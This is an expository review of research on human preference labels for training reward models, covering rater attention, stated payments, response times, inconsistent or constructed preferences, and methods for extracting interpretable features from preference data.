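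The theorem is correct, but its assumptions don't fully match how developers work. It assumes that labels never contain errors, but label frequencies reveal the size of a difference only because raters sometimes make errors. It also requires the method to succeed for every possible set of priorities, whereas a developer who already knows that medical accuracy matters more than style can give medical prompts extra weight without asking any rater.

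The theorem also assumes that raters only compare answers to the same prompt. They could instead choose which of two improvements matters more, such as correcting the dose in one answer or the spelling in another, still without giving a number. Kaufmann and colleagues point to a 1955 result in utility theory showing that, under reasonable conditions, such choices are enough to recover the scores except for their zero point and unit. So the original theorem shows that the usual question is too narrow, not that raters have to supply numbers.

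The spelling example is harder for a defender of Bradley-Terry scores to answer than the theorem. When almost everyone chooses correctly, the few wrong choices come mostly from slips and inattention. Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that 10% of labels were random, however large the difference between the two options. If slips are that common, the wrong choices contain hardly any information about which mistake is more serious. This weakens the reply that, with enough labels, the medical error would turn out to attract slightly fewer wrong choices.

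### What raters would pay

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters to pick the better answer in each pair and state the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five raters gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. Whitfill and Slocum reported that naming an amount made each judgement take about 6% to 10% longer.

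Money is a useful scale because five dollars is five times one dollar, while five stars may not be five times as good as one. Some raters give larger hypothetical amounts than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation.

They then trained one model on the amounts and another, using ordinary DPO, on the choices alone. On new pairs, the model trained on amounts predicted stated payments with a mean squared error 56% lower. It could have done better even if the amounts had been pure noise, although Whitfill and Slocum reason that the two models would then have done about equally well. Training to minimise squared error teaches a model how large payments usually are and to make less extreme predictions when the size is uncertain, and ordinary DPO doesn't teach either. Some of the 56% could therefore come from getting the general scale right,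 without any ability to tell large improvements from small ones. A correlation between predicted and stated sizes, like the one Kaufmann and colleagues use, would have separated the two explanations.

Another of their experiments is more convincing. Raters judged answers to three prompts, giving both choices and amounts. They then said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed only on those three prompts. A method that used the amounts identified the rater's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and a method that used only the choices did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the amounts led to the preferred model 92% of the time and the choices 33%.

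So the amounts contained information about trade-offs that the choices lacked. But the same people supplied the amounts and the overall verdicts, so they may have reached the verdicts by adding up their own amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

The benefit in full training is harder to see. The model trained with the stated payments favoured the better answer on 51.6% of new pairs, against 51.1% without them. Weighting each pair by its stated payment gave 56.7% and 52.8%. But differences of a few points don't mean much here, because the results depend heavily on the size of the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. With a smaller penalty the unweighted figures were 65% and 50%, and with a larger one both were 34%.

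The payments were all hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research which found that real and hypothetical payments are not very different. If raters exaggerate everything by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation removes the exaggeration. It would not remove exaggeration limited to topics that sound important, such as health. The division also removes real differences in how much raters care, since a rater who cares more about all the answers ends up with the same spread of amounts as one who hardly cares.

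On a small set of shared pairs, the raters agreed with one another about 67% of the time, so they were no more consistent than other raters. They also earned bonuses for agreeing, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would answer.

### Close answers and hidden flaws

A rater will only offer to pay for a correction if they notice the mistake. This is a problem for payments and choices alike, and Xing builds a model of labelling around it. The model replaces the Bradley-Terry assumption with this one:

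$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference, or how much better A would seem to a rater who had taken in everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta$ stands for attention, and when it is zero, the true difference has no effect on the choice. The default $\eta$ covers whatever pushes raters towards one answer regardless of its merits, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format.

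The equation comes from an economic theory called rational inattention. A rater gains something by choosing well, but each unit of information they process takes effort $\kappa$. The rater's best strategy produces choices that follow the equation, with attention equal to $1/\kappa$. Attention is high when judging takes little effort, such as noticing that an answer breaks off mid-sentence, and low when it takes a lot, such as checking whether a drug dose is right for a child. Xing treats the equation as a simplified description and doesn't claim that the theory yields it for every kind of labelling.

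A nearly even split between raters can have two causes. If the true difference is 0.1 and attention is 1, the log odds are 0.1, and 52.5% of raters choose the better answer. A true difference of 1 with attention of 0.1 gives the same log odds and percentage. Xing calls the first comparison hard because close, and the second hard because hidden. A Bradley-Terry model assigns a small gap to both, although in the second case one answer may contain a serious mistake that few raters caught.

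No analysis of the labels can tell these cases apart, since the labels depend only on the sum $\eta + \beta\Delta$. Even if defaults are zero, any set of true scores that puts the majority's choice ahead in every pair will fit the data perfectly, because some set of attention levels would have produced the observed votes. On this model, then, labels give only the order of the true scores unless someone knows how attention varies. If attention is the same for every pair, this problem disappears, because a constant $\beta$ only changes the units of the scores.

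Uneven attention can also make the order wrong. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0. The table shows a version in which raters compare each pair equally often.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Raters who choose the better answer | Share predicted by the best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 55% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 55% | 63% |
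| B and C | 1 | 1 | 73% | 65% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these votes are 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. Raters easily see why B is better than C, so B's score rises well above C's, but few see why A is better than C, so A's score stays low. The majority for A over B is too narrow to make up for this.

No set of scores could fit these votes exactly. If each answer has one score, the log odds around any loop must add up to zero, because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. Here the log odds are 0.2 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and −0.2 for C over A, which add up to 1. The best fit is a compromise that depends on how often raters see each pair. If the developer had collected many more comparisons of A with B, the best fit would have ranked A first, even with no change in the raters'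 opinions.

More labels of the same kind would leave this ranking as it is. They can help with a single pair, but Xing shows that the number needed climbs steeply as attention falls. Suppose there is no default and a developer wants to know which answer is better, with at most a chance $\alpha$ of getting it wrong. If the true difference is $\delta$ in one direction or the other, the number of labels $n$ must satisfy

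$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta\delta\,\tanh(\beta\delta/2)}$$

For a difference of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the developer needs at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least about 325 when attention is 0.1, whatever the method. A simple majority vote needs 11 and around 1,080. A tenfold drop in attention therefore requires roughly 80 to 100 times as many labels. Giving raters more time, or a tool that checks facts for them, may help far more than hiring more raters.

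The same reasoning counts against a common way to reduce the number of labels needed, which is to ask raters about the pairs where the reward model is least certain. In the standard model, a label is most informative when raters are expected to split evenly. But if they split evenly because they can't see the difference, the next label will be close to random.

### Looking for loops in Chatbot Arena votes

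Votes don't show attention, but they can show loops, so Xing looked for loops in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 language models. Xing excluded ties (31% of the votes) and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs.

Xing then split the log odds into a part that a single score per model can reproduce and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the total variation. Chance alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times, assuming that each model had a single score. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

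A single score per model is therefore only slightly wrong. Using the best single scores in place of the observed vote shares loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a correction for chance. That is 1% or less of the roughly 0.36 bits that a label supplies about the majority's choice, by the estimate above. The evidence for loops is also a little fragile, since it fell just short of the usual standard of significance when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

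Inattention is only one possible cause of the loops. The votes come from many visitors asking many kinds of question, and groups with different tastes can produce loops even if every visitor pays full attention and is perfectly consistent. Xing makes this point and offers the differences between types of question as tentative evidence. The excess was largest for coding, smaller for creative writing, and absent for mathematics. If loops came from answers that take a lot of effort to check, we would expect some in mathematics, where a wrong step can be very hard to spot. There were too few votes of each type for a firm conclusion.

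Inattention can do substantial harm even when the loop share is small, because the test detects only attention that varies from pair to pair. If visitors consistently favour a familiar format, each model gets a bonus for using it, and the votes still fit a single set of scores perfectly. If nobody ever notices a certain kind of mistake, the votes also show no loops, and the scores don't reflect that kind of mistake at all.

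### Timing the rater and watching their eyes

If labels can't separate a rater's attention from the size of a difference, the time the rater takes to choose might, and it is the easiest other signal to collect. In the bar experiment, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing calculates that the time of a single choice carried only 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, but that is hundreds of times more than the choice itself carried.

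Psychologists explain this pattern with the drift-diffusion model. A person deciding between A and B accumulates evidence that wobbles randomly but drifts towards the option they prefer, at a speed $v$ that reflects the strength of the preference. They choose when the total reaches a boundary, at $b$ for A or $-b$ for B. A cautious person has a distant boundary. The model gives both the chance of choosing A and the average time:

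$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

The chance of choosing A depends only on the product of $b$ and $v$. A hasty rater with a strong preference ($b=1$, $v=1$) and a cautious rater with a weak one ($b=2$, $v=0.5$) each choose A 88% of the time. The first takes 0.76 units of time on average and the second 3.05, so their average response times distinguish them.

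Response times also help when a preference is so strong that nearly everyone makes the same choice, which is where choices are least informative. With the boundary at 1, doubling the strength of a preference from 3 to 6 moves the share choosing A from 99.8% to nearly 100%, a change that is hard to detect, but it halves the average response time. Sawarni and colleagues prove that with response times, the error grows only polynomially with the size of the scores, instead of exponentially. Their experiments support this, but they simulated all the choices and times from the drift-diffusion model, so the results show only that the method works when that model is true.

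Response times could also matter when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A with strength 1 and 40% prefer B with strength 2. A wins 54% of the votes, although the average strength favours B. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the average strength from anonymous raters who each make a single choice. The method gives quick choices more weight than slow ones and estimates the boundary from the pattern of response times.

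Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and ten dollars later. They tried to recover the group's average preferences from a sample of decisions with the names removed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method scored 0.998, a small improvement over the score of about 0.994 from choices alone, and the task was simple. The method also assumes that all raters are equally cautious, and they acknowledge that in practice raters may not be. A rater who rushes to earn more per hour would appear to have very strong opinions.

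Response times are also harder to interpret for text, because a rater has to read two answers before choosing, and the reading may take much longer than the decision. Kaufmann and colleagues designed their method, ResponseRank, for this sort of problem. It sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest, without comparing times between raters, and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps in reward between the two answers. On simulated data, it matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

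Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times didn't help on real labels for language-model answers, even when they sorted the comparisons by length as well as by rater. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers supplied four labels for each pair. The crowdworkers also had to rate separate qualities and write justifications, so the response times may mostly reflect that work rather than the time spent choosing. The raters' own descriptions of their preferences as slight or clear raised accuracy on a separate test by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Agreement among the four raters raised it by 3 points, but this is a measure of choice frequency and requires four labels per pair.

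Response times have a more basic limitation. They measure how easily a rater can tell two answers apart, and the spelling mistake is easier to see than the medical one. A rater who spots it at once and then spends a minute puzzling over the medical advice would appear to care more about spelling. It is also unclear whether timing can distinguish pairs of close answers from pairs with a hidden flaw, as Xing hopes. People in the bar experiment could see every difference if they looked carefully, but a rater who has missed a wrong dose may hesitate between the answers just as if they were equally good.

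Eye movements might do better here, because they can show whether the rater looked at the sentence with the mistake in it. The only gaze data in this line of work come from the same experiment with the bars. For a given true difference, each extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as the rise from one of the three steps in the actual difference. Xing points out that the direction of cause is unclear, since people may look longer at an option they are already leaning towards.

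### Data that would settle the question

None of these experiments combined real answers from a language model with differences of known importance. A study that did would use pairs of answers that are identical except for one planted flaw, such as a misspelt word, a wrong date or a dangerous dose. Specialists would rate the seriousness of each flaw beforehand. At least 100 raters would then judge each pair, in random order, on a screen that asks only for a choice, so that the recorded times reflect how long they took to choose.

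A second group would judge the same pairs with the flaw highlighted. If the share choosing the better answer rises from 55% to 95%, the first group had mostly missed the flaw. If it stays at 55%, raters saw the flaw and didn't much mind it. Some pairs would need a harmless difference highlighted instead, because people may mark an answer down just for having something highlighted.

To measure size, a third group would choose between corrections to different answers, such as fixing the dose in one or the date in another. If Kaufmann and colleagues are right about what ordinary training recovers, the score gaps of a reward model trained on one label per pair should predict most of these choices. If Whitfill and Slocum are right, the score gaps should fail to predict choices about flaws that nearly everyone notices, but the amounts raters say they would pay for each correction should predict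 them. Charging some raters real money would show whether hypothetical amounts are good enough.

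## Whether raters have a preference before they are asked

Payments and response times can measure how strongly a rater prefers an answer only if the rater has a preference. Survey researchers have had reason to doubt that their respondents always hold the opinions they report since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, many respondents' answers varied as if chosen at random. Converse concluded that these answers were non-attitudes, meaning that they reflected no actual opinion. Later researchers found that the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

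Ghafouri and colleagues found what looks like a non-attitude in PRISM, a dataset where people scored answers with a slider. One person typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A stable opinion of the reply would be unlikely to produce such different scores.

Someone can also have opinions about the options without yet having combined them into a preference. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about two bets, one likely to win a small sum and the other with a small chance of winning a large sum. Many people chose the likely bet but put a higher price on the other. In a 1995 article, Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, so the form of the question affects the preference they express. In PRISM, one participant asked for a short story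 about chicken and dumplings and got advice on planning a cookbook. The participant scored this answer 100 on one occasion and 50 on another, perhaps thinking about the useful advice the first time and the missing story the second.

Another problem is that raters can take "helpful" in different senses. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. One item that Ghafouri and colleagues adapted from PRISM concerns a person in Geneva whose elderly parents keep falling. The answer is sympathetic, but it recommends the local Area Agency on Aging, an American institution. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean comforting might score this answer highly every time, while one who takes it to mean useful in Geneva might always score it low.

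### Repeated scores in two datasets

To find out how common such problems are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-duplicate items that the same person had rated. They report 683 pairs. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale.

They then kept only the cases where the prompt, answer and model were identical. This left 44 pairs with an average gap of 35 points. They read each pair and judged whether anybody could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They classed 25 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. Four looked like confusion or inattention, such as a score of 91 for an answer that only repeated the user's message. The last seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

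In their other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. It has no exact repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. Each person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points 71% of the time and differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to the reworded version.

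The three pairs gave different results. For two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% did, although the average ratings were almost the same (48 and 49), so some people must have rated the first version higher and others the second. For the reactor requests, 24% did, but the average also fell from 80 to 65. Ghafouri and colleagues think people were reacting to the wording. The two requests may also not be equivalent, since one is about ignoring alarms and the other is about maximising power output, which sounds more like an operator's job. A single researcher decided which requests counted as equivalent.

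### Two figures that need care

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of the similar pairs they rated, although the overall rate was only 20%. The median almost certainly comes from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs described in an appendix, 54.9% of which were inconsistent, and not from the 683 pairs printed beside it. In PluriHarms the two figures are close, with a median of 36.7% and an overall rate of 35.7%.

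The larger PRISM pool may not measure inconsistency. Its pairs seem to be matched by prompt alone, and PRISM's raters scored up to four different answers to the same prompt. Many of the pairs could therefore consist of a good answer and a bad one, which a careful rater should score differently. This would explain why the rate stays at 54% to 55% whether the prompts are identical or only loosely similar. The problem may affect the smaller pool too. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers.

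Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among requests on one theme, such as self-harm, relative to a random selection of that person's ratings. The measure did not require anyone to rate the same request twice. A rater who distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a request for a method could therefore look less consistent than one who rates both at 90.

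The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the ratings towards leniency, but raters who make finer distinctions could produce the same pattern.

The 18.6% may also be too high. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Those add up to 28, about 18.6% of the 150 prompts. If the figure comes from that sum, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

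### What the scores can't establish

The 44 exact repeats are better evidence, but they give only weak support to the broader worry about values. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, or questions of fact. Only four of the 44 pairs were about contested values, and Ghafouri and colleagues classed none of those four as non-attitudes. The method partly explains this pattern, because they judged each case by whether its content gave people anything to have a preference about.

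They selected these pairs because the scores differed, so the 57% is a share of the inconsistent repeats, not of all ratings. They say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. The cases also aren't independent. Three scores for one greeting make three pairs, so one person probably supplied three of the 44.

The biggest gap is between scores and choices, because a person can score answers inconsistently and still pick the same one every time. PRISM's participants often saw several answers together, so "Hi there!" might get 100 beside a rude reply and 50 beside a warmer one. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared scores with pairwise choices in expert judgements of aesthetic quality. Some experts gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and others 81% of the time. Their rankings were closer to the group's consensus when they made pairwise choices. But the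 study compared experts with each other, so it doesn't show whether each expert would have made the same choices again.

### Asking for the same choice again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether raters repeat their choices. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one answer drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the pairs (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

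People were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, so one might have expected unusually firm preferences. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so fewer than 32% may have reversed their choice. The margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way, and the difference in how often strong and slight preferences changed could be due to chance.

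InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If shown the same pairs again, they would probably have repeated at least that share of their own choices. This assumes that mood and chance affect each occasion separately, in which case people should agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with one another.

A rate like 68% can have several causes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking raters by giving them some pairs twice, and they model the result like this:

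$$P(\text{same choice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

$\eta$ is the share of pairs that the rater judges carefully, and $\delta$ measures how unstable even a careful judgement is. A rate of 68% means that $\eta(1-\delta)$ is 0.36. The rater could be careful on 36% of pairs and perfectly stable on those, or careful on every pair but with no stable preference on 64% of them. Liu and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small, so they treat a low rate as a sign of poor work and suggest tying pay to the rate. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right about questions of value, tying pay to the rate would penalise honest people for having no settled opinion.

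A weak preference on every pair could also produce 68% agreement between two sessions, since someone who picks their favoured answer 80% of the time will repeat their choice on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ of pairs. A third session wouldn't distinguish this person from someone with firm preferences on 36% of pairs and none on the rest, because both would choose the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. Ten sessions would easily distinguish them, because the person with firm preferences would make the same choice every time on 36% of pairs, compared with only 11% for the person with weak preferences.

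### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, rather than comparing AI answers, based on details such as the years of life each patient would gain. Six pairs of patients reappeared throughout the study, mixed in with dozens of others. The main analysis covers 52 people.

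When one patient had an obviously stronger claim, people made their usual choice 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs they did so 86% to 88% of the time, so two answers from the same person to the same pair would match about three times in four. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail. On the controversial pairs, people were least consistent when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. The correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.54, which may be somewhat inflated because the researchers also used the repeated choices to estimate the weights. Still, people would behave this way if they had real priorities and applied them with some error.

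Some judgements about AI answers are stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and later rated some of the same pairs in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. One point is a quarter of the scale's range, but Ghafouri and colleagues' guidelines for five-point scales also treat a one-point difference as consistent.

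### Defending a choice they didn't make

People can also lose track of a choice they have just made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen, and in 91% of those cases the participant did not object. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it for giving specific and accurate information.

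Those 91% of choices may still have reflected real preferences. The page displayed only one answer, so participants had nothing to compare it with. Some may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, since 40% of participants gave some sign of awareness. Others defended the swapped answer with points that appeared only in the answer they had originally picked. A person can also have a real preference between two unfamiliar texts and forget which was which. The swap came after the choice, so the experiment gives more reason to distrust raters' explanations than their labels.

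### Noise, carelessness and averaging

Defenders of the standard method could argue that all this is noise that a better statistical model can handle, for instance by estimating how reliable each rater is and how hard each question is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a model might fit the data, but object that it wouldn't tell a developer whether to remove a label because it reflects a non-attitude or ask a better question because the preference was constructed. Their objection is fair for future data collection. Still, the noise model describes people's choices well in the kidney study, where they mostly changed their minds about close calls.

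Ghafouri and colleagues say that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, which counts against the simpler explanation that raters are careless and better checks would solve the problem. The kidney study supports them. Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, and the remaining data still showed inconsistent choices. On the controversial pairs, participants also spent longer on choices that went against their usual one (11 to 14 seconds on average) than on their other choices (9 to 10 seconds).

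The most important defence for developers is that random changes of mind cancel out over many labels. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that systematic changes don't cancel out, but they trained no reward model, so they can't say how much harm these changes do. Wu trained reward models after reversing a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank faster than accuracy, halving once about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

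Most of the shrinkage in the reward gap, which Wu treats as damage that accuracy figures hide, is what the Bradley-Terry model should produce when some labels are reversed. If 90% of raters prefer an answer and 16% of labels are then reversed at random, only 77% of the labels will favour it. The gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but the better answer still scores higher.

Errors that all go one way do much more harm than random errors. When Wu reversed every label on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were reversed at random. Raters with no preference would do less harm than reversing every close label, because they would get only about half of the close pairs wrong, but raters who all leaned the same way could do more.

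### Tired or distressed raters

Raters who work under the same conditions might favor the same kinds of answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long periods with distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. Unlike a preference that comes from background or culture, this one might change after a week of easier work.

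They illustrate the possible effect with made-up numbers. Suppose that 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and that strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the reassuring answer. If the labels would otherwise have split evenly, 53% would favour reassurance, and collecting more labels would not change that share. This raises the reassuring answer's score by 0.12 relative to the other. Reinforcement learning can amplify the effect. With a penalty $\beta$ of 0.1, the best model according to these scores would have odds of giving the reassuring answer $e^{0.12/0.1} \approx 3.3$ times as high as without the strained raters.

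Nobody has measured these quantities in preference labelling. There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, and psychologists have found that mood affects how people evaluate things. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that applying these findings to preference labels is a hypothesis. They predict that raters' preference for reassurance grows with exposure to distressing content, but testing this would require records of each rater's work, which companies keep private. Their planned pilot study would look for reassuring language in the output of three versions of an open model, but they acknowledge that a positive result couldn't be traced to the raters' state.

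Ordinary tiredness would be easier to study. Researchers who randomised the order of the prompts could use timestamps and rater identifiers to check whether people choose differently late in a session.

### A test with enough repeats

To settle whether raters have preferences before they are asked, researchers would need to have the same people choose between the same pairs of AI answers about ten times over several weeks, with many other pairs in between. The repeated pairs should include some where one answer has an obvious error, some where the answers barely differ, some about contested moral questions, and a few greetings. The researchers would randomise which answer appears on the left and let half the participants say "no preference".

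They would also vary the conditions. In some sessions people would first read about biased chatbots, or work through a batch of distressing conversations. In others, the question would ask which answer is "more informative" or "more comforting" instead of "more helpful". Each explanation predicts a different result:

| What the rater has | Choices under the same conditions | Choices when conditions change |
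|---|---|---|
| A weak but real preference | Favour one answer at a steady rate, more often when the difference is larger | Stay much the same |
| No preference | Split about evenly, with many people choosing "no preference" if they can | Still split about evenly, unless a cue such as length decides |
| A constructed preference | Fairly steady | Shift towards whatever the rater has just been thinking about |
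| Their own meaning of "helpful" | Steady for each rater, but different between raters | Raters agree more when the question is specific |

The researchers would then train two reward models, one without the labels from unstable pairs and one without an equal number of randomly chosen labels. If the first model predicts new raters' repeated choices no better than the second, developers can keep treating unstable labels as noise. If it does better mainly on moral questions, Ghafouri and colleagues were right that the problem lies mainly there.

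Asking raters some questions a second time would be a cheap first step. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would cost another $250. This would be enough to find which kinds of question people most often change their minds about, and the ten-session test could then focus on those.

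## What reasons and values can be read back out of the labels

A rater who picks the balanced answer about abortion in each of ten sessions has a stable preference, but no single label shows the reason for it. With thousands of labels, researchers can look for features that are more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature on which the paired answers differ, so labels could show whether raters favor it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which answer raters chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the answers, so a developer can check for them before paying anyone to label.

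### Features the paired answers share

Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, where $f_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the answer and $w_k$ is how much raters care about it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of choosing A over B are then

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \sum_k w_k\,\big(f_k(A) - f_k(B)\big)$$

If the two answers in every pair have the same amount of a feature, the difference is zero, so the feature's weight drops out and the labels would look the same however much raters cared about it. For example, if no answer about abortion takes a religious perspective, no number of labels will show whether raters would have liked one.

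Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. If the more balanced answer is always longer by the same amount, the labels reveal only the combined effect of balance and length.

The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets show that what labels can reveal about people's values depends on the answers being compared. Both projects gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found that these answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model for answers with different values, and those answers differed more in substance, such as whether they raised social justice or the environment. PRISM's labels can therefore show whether people want a chatbot to discuss abortion at all, but they are less useful for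 showing which moral considerations people want it to raise.

### From two answers to a list of features

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's in each pair.

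They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns a set of features (32 in this case) and describes each pair using only a few of them, four on average. It is trained to reconstruct the original difference as closely as possible from those few features. A feature is positive when answer A has more of it, negative when B does, and zero when it doesn't distinguish them. This step doesn't use the labels.

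At this point a feature is only a column of numbers. To describe it in words, a language model reads five pairs of answers with large values for that feature and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". A second model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values.

The last step brings in the labels. A logistic regression predicts the rater's choice from one feature at a time:

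$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\beta_j$ is its effect on the choice, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Raters often prefer longer answers and refusals are usually short, so without controlling for word count, a dislike of short answers could look like a dislike of refusals.

Movva and colleagues report each effect as the difference in answer A's win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where answer B has more. An effect of −31 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other answer wins about 65.5%.

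### How much of the choice the features explain

To see how much these features miss, Movva and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the same labels. They compared the two by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives A better odds in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won, so guessing scores 0.5.

On average over five datasets, the features scored 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. These few describable features achieved an average of 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, but the share varied widely between datasets. It was 93% on LMArena, which was labelled by the site's visitors, 77% on PRISM, and 30% on HH-RLHF, which was labelled by Anthropic's crowdworkers.

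On HH-RLHF, a regression on the full embeddings achieved only about half of the reward model's gain, so the autoencoder is only part of the reason for the gap. Much of the information was already missing from the embeddings. The reward model may have learned details that embeddings don't represent precisely, or judgements that are hard to describe.

Community Alignment allows another check, because many of its raters explained their choices. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the four features most active in each pair, and found at least one match for 60.4% of the explanations. When the four features were chosen at random from the inactive ones, it found a match for 33.3%. A match only required the same topic, so an explanation praising bullet points would match a feature about avoiding them. The active features therefore often correspond to topics raters mention,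 but the test doesn't show that they correctly identify whether raters liked or disliked what they mentioned.

Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that Findeis and colleagues published in 2025, relies more heavily on language models. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a model judges answers by them. The inverse method starts from existing choices between answers. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that would explain the choices. The method then groups similar principles and ranks them by testing them on the data.

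Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their own method with the top ten from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs and 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's were statistically significant predictors of choices. When they put both sets into the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21, so each method found something the other had missed.

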